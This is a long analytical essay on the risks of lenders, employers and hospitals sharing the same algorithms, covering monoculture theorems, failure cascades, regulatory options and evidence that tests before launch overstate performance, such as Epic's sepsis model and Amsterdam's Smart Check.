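Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing the most accurate model available does not always improve decisions overall, even without an unusual event such as a broken data feed. Defenders of shared models therefore cannot assume that better decisions overall will offset the harm to people who lose out.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm that both firms can get from the same vendor. The two firms' staff are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate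 still available, and candidates accept any offer. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure overall quality by adding the values of the two people hired.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. The standard descriptions of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan use include the Mallows Model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the staff and by 2.2 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 60.2%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

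| | Rival relies on its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm relies on its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each firm's hires then average 6.19 in quality, but they would have averaged 6.21 if both firms had continued to rely on their staff. Economists call this Braess's paradox, after a road network where opening a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

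The loss comes from the second hire. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than either firm's staff, but when both firms use it, they make the same mistakes. It ranks the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, and then neither firm hires her. When the firms rank candidates separately, one can still hire her if the other makes a mistake, and she goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem holds under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is worth more, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second then does better with a fresh ranking than with a copy of its rival's. The second condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm then leaves better candidates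 behind. If both hold, then however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose and that would lower the total quality of the people they hire.

The proof raises the algorithm's accuracy step by step, starting from the staff's level. At that level, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own staff, because a fresh ranking is worth having. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. Somewhere between these levels the firm is indifferent:

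U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

U_A is the average value of the first person hired if the first firm uses the algorithm, and U_H is the average if it uses its human staff. U_AH is the average value of the second person hired when the first firm uses the algorithm and the second uses its staff, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. The left side is the total quality when both firms use the algorithm. When both use their staff, the total is U_H + U_HH. By the second condition, U_HH is larger than U_AH, so the total is higher when both firms use their staff. This remains true if the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, but both firms then strictly prefer the algorithm.

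The theorem shows that this loss can happen, but the examples suggest it is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, with three candidates and two firms, the shared algorithm lowers total quality by about 4%. In another, with four candidates and three firms, each firm averages 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The loss disappears once the algorithm is much better than the staff. The theorem's conditions also do not always hold. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by making an equally accurate one of its own. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that the harm stays modest if firms can choose freely whether to share a model.

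Lending also differs from the model, in which each firm has one vacancy. A bank wants thousands of borrowers, so losing one matters less to it than losing a candidate does to such a firm. The model's numbers therefore don't apply to loans. But it shows a gap in supervision that affects lending as well as hiring, because a regulator who compared the algorithm with the staff at each firm separately would find it better at both firms and approve it twice.

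### How one failure triggers others

In a cascade, errors spread from one system to the next. Suppose a bank's fraud model wrongly freezes a thousand accounts. The customers then miss payments to a card issuer, an insurer, a phone company and a second bank. Each firm's model may wrongly classify the missed payments as a sign of financial trouble and cut the customers off, which leads to more missed payments elsewhere.

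Say that every failure can reach four other systems, and that each of the four fails as a result with probability p. On average, a failure directly triggers R = 4p others. Each of those triggers R more, so the expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1.

| p | R | Expected total of failed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
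| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | no finite limit |

When p rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the expected damage rises fivefold. A firm that tested its own system would see only that its failure rate in such cases had risen from 20% to 24%, and might reasonably decide that preventing the increase wasn't worth much money. Most of the benefit of a more robust system would go to other firms further down the chain, so, as with mistaken refusals, a firm that considers only its own losses will spend too little.

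Past incidents are a poor guide to which situation a market is in. At p = 0.24, a third of first failures trigger no others, compared with 41% at p = 0.20, so the two markets would look much the same after a handful of incidents. The average of 25 comes mostly from rare cascades that are far larger. If p reached 0.30, about 60% of cascades would still die out on their own, and the rest would spread until they ran out of systems to reach.

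The calculation is useful for showing how sharply the danger can rise near R = 1, but it can't predict the size of any real cascade. It assumes an unlimited number of systems that haven't yet failed, whereas in a real market two chains of failures soon reach the same firm, so the largest totals are too high. It also treats every system as equally connected, although a credit bureau reaches far more than four others and a small lender may reach none. It keeps p constant, but a firm that can cope with one failing partner may not survive three, so the risk can rise as a cascade grows. It assumes that the four neighbours fail independently, which is wrong if they share a supplier. It ignores the chance that someone notices the problem in time and stops it. It counts failures without measuring harm, so a delayed marketing email counts as much as a frozen bank account. Above all, p is an invented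 number, and a regulator would need records of how real failures spread to estimate it.

### Manheim's five types of failure

Systems can also harm one another even when none of them is faulty. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts such failures into five types. In all of them, a system pursues its goal using a simplified picture of the world that omits or misrepresents what other systems will do.

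| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several systems together push conditions beyond what at least one of them was prepared for | Fishing fleets in separate regions each take what looks like a safe catch, and the whole stock collapses |
| Coordination failure | Systems with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that they do less science |
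| Adversarial optimisation | One party learns how another's system works and exploits its weak points | A trader makes purchases that lure other programs into buying |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One party gives another's system false evidence or hides true evidence | Sellers post fake reviews to distort a rating |
| Goal co-option | An opponent gains control of something the system runs on or relies on | An attacker changes the labels in a lender's training data |

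Accidental steering is the most relevant type for regulators, because everyone involved may be honest and competent. In one of Manheim's simplified models, each system i controls one quantity xᵢ and can't see the others. The result that they all care about improves with the total, until the total passes a threshold T:

G = a + Σxᵢ while Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ once Σxᵢ > T

Suppose five lenders' models each predict that mortgages in one town will be profitable, and each lender lends £20 million there. The town can absorb £80 million before house prices rise so far relative to wages that borrowers start to default. Any four of the lenders could have done this safely, but all five together lend £100 million and every one of them loses money, even though each lender's plan was sound on the evidence it had.

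Even very simple programs can interact badly. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Both followed fixed formulas and did not use machine learning.

Manheim's examples come mostly from human institutions and basic software. He thought that the failures seen by 2018 had caused little disruption, but he expected them to get worse as systems became more sophisticated and more common. The paper is therefore a list of things to look for, with no estimate of how often they occur. By his definition, a failure must damage the system's own results, and he sets aside harm from biased training data. So if five lenders share a model with a fault that mainly hurts the people they refuse, that fault doesn't fit easily into any of his five types.

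### The powers regulators would need

Supporters of collective supervision first want information, because a common cause is hard to deal with until someone knows where it is. The ECB's study recommends better data on who uses AI and stronger oversight of critical providers. The UK is setting up such oversight through a regime for critical third parties. A register of the models and data sources behind each lender's decisions would let a regulator see within an hour that five lenders depend on one bureau. To deal with that dependence, the regulator would also have to get any fault fixed at the source, or require some of the lenders to keep a second model or data source ready.

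Another way to prevent many systems from failing together is to find the fault before anyone adopts the model. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has asked governments to test the most advanced AI models more before release, as Lyon reports in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (2026). As chair of the Financial Stability Board, he told the G20 governments that the risks of such models "will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). A British regulator can't easily fix a fault in a model that an American company supplies to banks in 40 countries. Tests before release would still miss many faults of the kind that shut out the 184 applicants, because those faults arise from how lenders combine a score with their own data and thresholds.

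To stop failures spreading from one firm to another, regulators need firms to withstand a partner's failure and to recover quickly from their own. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to other central bankers, Breeden said that authorities should expect simultaneous disruption at several firms to become more common, and should improve the stress tests that prepare for it. She was mainly concerned with cyber attacks, but also with failures like the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve machine learning. She asked whether important firms should have to keep a completely separate back-up system, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines. She also raised the idea of letting one bank take over another's basic services, as Ukraine has planned for since 2022.

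Such measures reduce p in the branching calculation. Lowering it from 0.24 to 0.20 cuts the expected total from 25 systems to 5. Regulators could also reduce the number of systems that each failure reaches, for example by requiring a person to check any unusual batch of data before it passes to the next firm. With three links instead of four and p still at 0.24, R falls to 0.72 and the expected total to about 3.6. Either measure would benefit the market far more than the firm that pays for it, which is the main argument for making it compulsory.

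Problems caused by systems reacting to one another need a different remedy, because each system may be working properly. In its July report, the Bank asks whether regulators have the visibility, indicators and means of intervention to contain collective behaviour. Breeden mentioned simulated markets for studying how agents herd, and "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. She also suggested that designers might build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The savings agents, for example, might have to spread large withdrawals over several days. Such a rule works only if it binds all of them, since any agent free to ignore it would get its owner's money out first.

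Before anyone can stop an agent, they have to know whose it is. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without that information, a regulator who saw £2 billion leaving a bank could not tell whether savers' agents or thieves were moving it, or know whom to call. Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve every action an agent takes, so the records would have to be generated automatically.

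Such powers also create risks. If a regulator tells every lender to make the same correction and the correction is wrong, all the lenders will make the same mistake. It would be safer to set a result that lenders must achieve, such as a limit on the number of sound applicants whom all of them refuse, and let each lender decide how to meet it. A register of every bank's weak points would also be very useful to an attacker. An emergency stop halts sound systems along with faulty ones, so a problem at one bank could leave customers of other banks unable to pay their rent.

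Central banks already have committees, data and legal powers for examining the financial system as a whole. Outside finance, it is much less clear who would supervise systems collectively. Employers and benefits agencies also use models to make decisions about people, and shared software can shut out a job applicant just as it can a borrower. An applicant whom the same screening program rejected at 50 companies could complain about any one of them, but she would probably never learn that the rejections had a common cause, and it is hard to name an authority responsible for finding out.

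## The view that shared models and existing controls are safe enough

Fifty companies that use the same screening program may all reject the same applicant, but she wouldn't necessarily have found a job if each had used a different one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan of MIT conclude that this kind of monoculture is less of a problem than its critics say, although Raghavan had earlier helped to prove that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of the people firms hire. The financial industry separately argues that firms can manage AI with the controls and laws they already have. Hedden and Raghavan don't claim that existing regulation is adequate, and the industry's global trade body accepts that models could fail together.

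### Three candidates for two jobs

The best-known objection to monoculture is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose. If 100 people want 90 jobs, ten go without under any system. They add that rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by the next, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up heads the shared list.

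They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person, one after the other. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

- With one shared ranking there are six possible orders. C is left jobless in the two that put C last, or 2 cases in 6.
- With two independent rankings there are 36 possible pairs. C is left jobless if the first firm prefers A (two orders) and the second puts B above C (three orders), which makes six pairs. Another six arise when the first firm prefers B and the second puts A above C. That makes 12 cases in 36.

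The chance is one in three either way. Separate rankings also protect a group from exclusion less well than one might expect, because people can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. If each of the 90 firms has a different favourite, someone they all rank second gets no job. Sharing an algorithm is more dangerous than using separate ones if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom. If none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out entirely, while separate algorithms could still shut one out by accident.

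Separate rankings can also leave the same person without a job year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again, whereas reversing a shared ranking would give the person at the bottom a job.

### Loans without a fixed number of places

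These results depend on there being a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would leave fewer people out if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, but they object that this amounts to assuming there are more jobs. They think lending resembles hiring, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

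That assumption is doubtful for small loans. The bank in the earlier example refuses people because their estimated risk is 12% or more, not because it has run out of money. Lending £5,000 to each of the 920 sound applicants whom five identical models all refuse would take £4.6 million across five banks. Benefits fit the assumption even less well, since an agency must pay every family that qualifies, and wrongly refusing one family doesn't free a place for another. Even in hiring, the first stage may use a threshold. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a screening company that scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

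With a threshold, separate models do help applicants who would repay. In a lending simulation, *Systemic Fairness* (2023) found that adding a second lender made it easier for these applicants to get approved. But separate models also help applicants who won't repay. Each bank in the earlier example approves 25% of future defaulters, so if the banks' errors are unrelated and everyone keeps applying until approved, five banks together approve 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of future defaulters.

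| | Identical models | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound applicants who get a loan | 8,280 | 9,200 |
| Future defaulters who get a loan | 200 | 610 |
| Share of loans that go bad | 2.4% | 6.2% |

The 920 extra sound customers are worth £460,000 to the banks, and the 410 extra defaults cost them £2.05 million. Ignoring the harm of default to borrowers, the separate models are better overall only if being refused everywhere costs a sound applicant more than about £1,730.

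*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) shows how large this effect can become. Suppose 20 banks each judge 90% of good borrowers and 90% of bad ones correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Nearly every good borrower eventually gets a loan, but so do 88% of the bad ones. A single filter shared by all the banks would give the same loss rate if it were right only 53% of the time. However, the loss rate alone makes the shared filter look better than it is, because it would also refuse 47% of good borrowers. When Shaffer compared profits in another example, with more good borrowers and smaller losses on bad ones, the shared filter had to be about 90% accurate to earn the banks as much as their separate filters did.

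Banks also react to the risk of lending to people other lenders have refused. Texas McCombs' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers* describes research on bank loans of more than $1 million, made between 2014 and 2019. Lenders charged higher rates where more banks competed, because they feared that a rival had already turned the borrower down for a good reason. The same fear could lead banks to tighten their thresholds, and some of the 920 would then lose their loans again. Lending therefore falls somewhere between a fixed number of places and a fixed threshold. Hedden and Raghavan are right that extra approvals have a downside, but their equal odds don't apply to credit.

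### Creel's case for randomised decisions

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher at Northeastern University, wants firms to add some randomness to their decisions. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject a system of shared screening if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) adds an argument from the philosopher John Broome. He argues that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving each a chance of getting it. It would then be odd to give one patient no chance because her probability of survival is 49% and the other's is 51%. Broome therefore proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery would sometimes favour a very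 weak claim over a very strong one.

Jain and colleagues answer Hooker by limiting the lottery to applicants near the cut-off. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the top 125 get places outright, and the next 250 compete for the other 125, with better odds for higher scores. In a simulation, this lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2%. When three or more organisations each held such a lottery, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%. But the simulation lets one person win several places. In hiring, someone with five offers accepts one, and the other firms move down their lists even without a lottery.

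Hedden and Raghavan reply to Creel that getting past a screening program is worth little to applicants who still don't get the job. They add that job applicants have unequal claims, and that Broome offers no real argument for giving weaker claims a chance. Even if fairness did require chances of 90% and 10%, they argue, a system that gives 100% and 0% comes closer to that than one that gives 50% each. They also argue that a shared model can include a lottery.

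The comparison with 50% each is an argument against a coin toss, but not against a weighted lottery, which could aim for 90% and 10% directly. The last answer would achieve much of what Creel wants, because the same people would no longer lose everywhere if firms shared a model but each made its own random draw.

Lenders would have to design such a lottery carefully. Suppose 200 applicants have an estimated risk between 12% and 14%, and each of five banks randomly approves half of those who apply. Only one in 32 would be refused by all five, so about 194 would get loans, nearly as many as if every bank had raised its threshold to 14%. For only half of the applicants to get loans, each bank would have to approve about 13%.

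Randomness can't make up for missing data either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors due to random choices during training from errors due to the sample. It proves that, for suitably stable learning methods, training several models on the same data with fresh random choices makes it much less likely that all of them fail a person whom one run would usually get right. But if the data contain nobody from some group of good borrowers, every model may reject that group. When the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people includes none of its members 37% of the time.

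### Effort and gaming

The second objection concerns what applicants can do to improve their chances. One version is that a single model leaves a rejected applicant no way to do better elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent model would take account of new qualifications and recent work. They add that rewarding people for sending more applications favours those with time and money.

The other worry is that everyone will learn to trick the one shared model. Suppose a trick adds 30 points to an applicant's score on one model and nothing on any other, while real improvement adds 10 points on all of them. If every firm uses that one model, the trick raises the score more than real improvement does. If the firms use the average of five models, the trick adds only 6 points, less than real improvement. If each firm uses its own model, applicants still have a reason to use tricks, because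 they can trick one firm and take the job there. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that some of these considerations favor a shared model and others favor separate ones, which seems right.

### What separate models can learn

Hedden and Raghavan take the third objection more seriously. Firms that judge candidates separately have more information between them than one ordinary model, so they may hire better people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that real firms already share many errors, and that a firm can profit by finding good candidates the shared model overlooks.

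They also cite a limit on the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose freely between shared and private advice, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of advice. If at least half the value of the best-case hires lies in people whom other firms have already hired, the actual total includes that value. Otherwise, at least half lies in people who are still available, and the firms could do at least that well by switching advice. Since no firm gains by switching, they are already doing at least that well.

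A guarantee of half is weak, although losses are usually smaller. The proof also assumes that advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A broken field in a credit bureau's files can make this false for the people it affects, and without some condition like this the loss has no limit. The guarantee covers only the value of those hired, not the harm to people who are rejected.

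Hedden and Raghavan's main proposal is to combine many models into one, called an ensemble, for instance by averaging their scores. In their hiring simulations the ensemble chose the best people, separate models came close behind, and one ordinary shared model did worst. Averaging helps because unrelated errors partly cancel:

error of the average = σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ is the typical error of one model, n is the number of models, and ρ is the fraction of the error variance common to all the models. In the simulations σ is 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, so averaging five models reduces the error to 0.22. If a fifth of the variance is common, the error falls only to 0.30, and adding more models could never bring it below 0.22. An ensemble of five banks' models would therefore still refuse the woman whose credit limit is missing from the file they all use.

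The most important concession for lending concerns exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them. If the first few recruiters ignore a candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing her to others and never discover its mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple model of repeated choices between two options, that groups learning separately are more likely in the long run to reveal which option is better. In a more realistic simulation of hiring, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, separate models again did better than one ordinary model. The ensemble led to the best hires and revealed who was good about as well as separate models did. Banks have the same problem, because if five banks refuse the same people, none of them finds out who would have repaid.

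Hedden and Raghavan admit that an ensemble may be impractical. Someone would have to reproduce each firm's data and judgement, and rival banks have little reason to help. Their best defence of monoculture therefore applies to a kind of shared model that firms may never build.

### The industry's case against prescriptive rules

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents trade bodies in Europe, Asia and the United States, set out the industry's case in July 2026 in its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft practices. GFMA (2026) broadly supported the draft but wanted it to remain a set of principles, with the examples clearly optional. It argued that banks already have procedures for model risk, cyber security and suppliers, so a separate set for AI would duplicate work. It also argued that rigid rules for a particular technology would soon be out of date,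 that global firms would struggle with different rules in each country, and that a low-risk internal tool should need less documentation and review than a system that affects customers.

GFMA welcomed the draft's recognition that not adopting AI also has risks. Suppose a bank has 9,200 sound loan applicants a year, and its officers wrongly refuse 15% of them while a new model would refuse 10%. If a rule delays the model by a year, the bank wrongly refuses 460 more people. This is a good argument against needless delay, but a bank can make it only if it has measured how often its officers are wrong.

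The letter gives limited support to the view that existing controls are enough. GFMA says that approval before launch is insufficient for systems whose capabilities can change later. It reports that banks may lack the information and bargaining power to manage their AI providers, and it wants authorities to treat reliance on a few providers as a risk to the whole system. A reader can therefore accept most of its case for light rules on each firm and still want collective supervision.

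GFMA is less convincing when it says firms are best placed to decide how to judge which uses are material. It would have firms consider the effect on customers, but let each one choose how. The lender could still judge how material its loan model is by the size of the portfolio, and barely review the model.

The UK's conduct regulator, the FCA, has taken a position close to the industry's. In Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026), the FCA's Sara Woodroffe called its decision not to seek new legislation proportionate. But its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had said in June that regulation must evolve because it can't keep pace with AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). The FCA may also use its existing powers more forcefully. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*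 reports that lawyers expect it to act over failings it has detected at more than 200 financial firms. If they are right, existing rules may be strong enough to punish poor controls, but many firms' controls have been inadequate.

### Does existing law already cover the harm?

Banks have an interest in avoiding new rules, so support from outside the industry is more persuasive. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law professor at the University of Virginia argues that US discrimination law already provides most of what campaigners for new algorithmic fairness rules want. This is plausible for a single employer, whose duty not to discriminate still applies when it buys software.

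The best objection to this view is that the law is applied to one employer's decisions at a time. Bommasani and colleagues explain that US guidelines call for testing each job separately. A job can attract scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Suppose five employers each recommend 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.83, so every job passes. Among Black applicants who try all five employers, about 3% get no recommendation if the employers' decisions are unrelated, but 50% get none if the employers share a model. An investigator who checked the jobs one by one would see the same figures in both cases.

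Discrimination law gives even less help to people refused for reasons unconnected with race, sex or another protected characteristic. If five lenders turn down the same customers because a card issuer doesn't report credit limits, those customers have no discrimination claim unless the missing data harms a protected group more than others.

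## Do tests before launch predict performance in use?

Safety cases and validation are much less useful if tests before launch don't predict performance in use well. The best evidence comes from hospitals because, unlike lenders, they usually find out what happened to every patient, whether or not the model flagged them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted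 the model.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63.

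Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. It flagged only 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's definition of sepsis, rather than an arithmetical mistake, made its model look more accurate. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore got credit for predicting what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores produced after treatment began. Epic disputed the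 alert threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better.

Other Epic models have had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external tests from 22 studies.

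| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model did about as well as Epic had reported, so a supplier's test can be accurate. But an accurate average may not predict how well a model will work at a particular hospital, because performance varies widely between hospitals. The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within one network of nine hospitals, and even the deterioration model's ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, excluding studies of Covid patients.

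### A better model and a harder test

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had retrained the model this way. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. Staff also had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

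Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested its retrained copy of Epic's sepsis model before showing any scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, slightly better than Epic's results. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a sign that the doctor might already suspect sepsis. Across three standard definitions of sepsis, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

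How researchers count can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a copy without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays and scored it in three ways:

- They first took one score per stay, which is the usual method. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one.
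- When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as staff would receive them, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.
- When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

The usual method discards false alarms that occur days before a patient develops sepsis. Muting makes those alarms harmful, because an early false alert can silence the true one a few hours later. All three results came from the same model and the same patients. A hospital that read only the first figure would have expected a useful tool, but its nurses would probably have learned to ignore the alerts.

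### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The city built a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to do the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

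Amsterdam took more precautions than most. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city's team trained an interpretable model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted Deloitte, and planned for staff to review every application the model flagged. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates still objected that the experiment was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

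The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the model and its results, found that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

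The team corrected this by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had deserved investigation and more weight to cases in which they had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, which was how the city defined fairness, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city told residents that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated most groups more equally.

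In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding real problems. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The project manager wanted another year of testing but admitted that the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

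The model probably produced the extra flags because its threshold, which would have been easy to raise, was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in 12 even if the model treated both groups alike. The pilot may therefore have been too small to show which group the model disadvantaged, though it was large enough to show that the earlier test had been too optimistic.

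### Detecting drift

Even an accurate test can go out of date through drift, when new kinds of people apply or the same kinds become riskier. The population stability index can detect a change in who applies, but only across a few broad groups. SafeML, a set of methods developed by Koorosh Aslansefat of the University of Hull and others, compares the full distributions of the training data and the live data. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes how to use it. During training, the software stores the distribution of each input for each answer the model can give. In use, it collects a batch of recent cases, groups them by the model's answers and measures how far each input's distribution has moved from the stored one. If the distance is small, the system carries on. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more cases, and if it is much too large, a person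 takes over.

One of the distances SafeML can use is the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. For a single input it equals

W = ∫ |F_train(x) − F_live(x)| dx

where F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less. In the earlier case of the card issuer that stops reporting credit limits, suppose the affected 6% of applicants go from showing 25% of their credit in use to showing 90%. The distance is 0.06 × 65, or 3.9 percentage points. It would also be 3.9 if every applicant used 3.9 points more credit after Christmas. The missing limits could lead the bank to refuse hundreds of sound applicants, while the Christmas spending may be harmless, so someone still has to find out what caused the alarm.

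To judge whether a live batch is further from the training data than chance would explain, the software draws many random samples from familiar data and calculates what share of them are at least as far away. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025), a simulated vehicle stops relying on its sign-recognition model if that share is 1% or less. A bank that ran this check with the same limit every day on 50 unrelated inputs would get at least one false alarm on about 39% of days. A lower limit would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes, which are also harder to detect in small batches.

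Farhad and colleagues suggest setting the limit by measuring how far the test cases the model got wrong lie from the training data. In their experiments, those cases lay further away than the ones it got right. But the experiments in both papers used traffic signs and simulated driving, so a lender could try SafeML but would have no evidence from them that it works on loans.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

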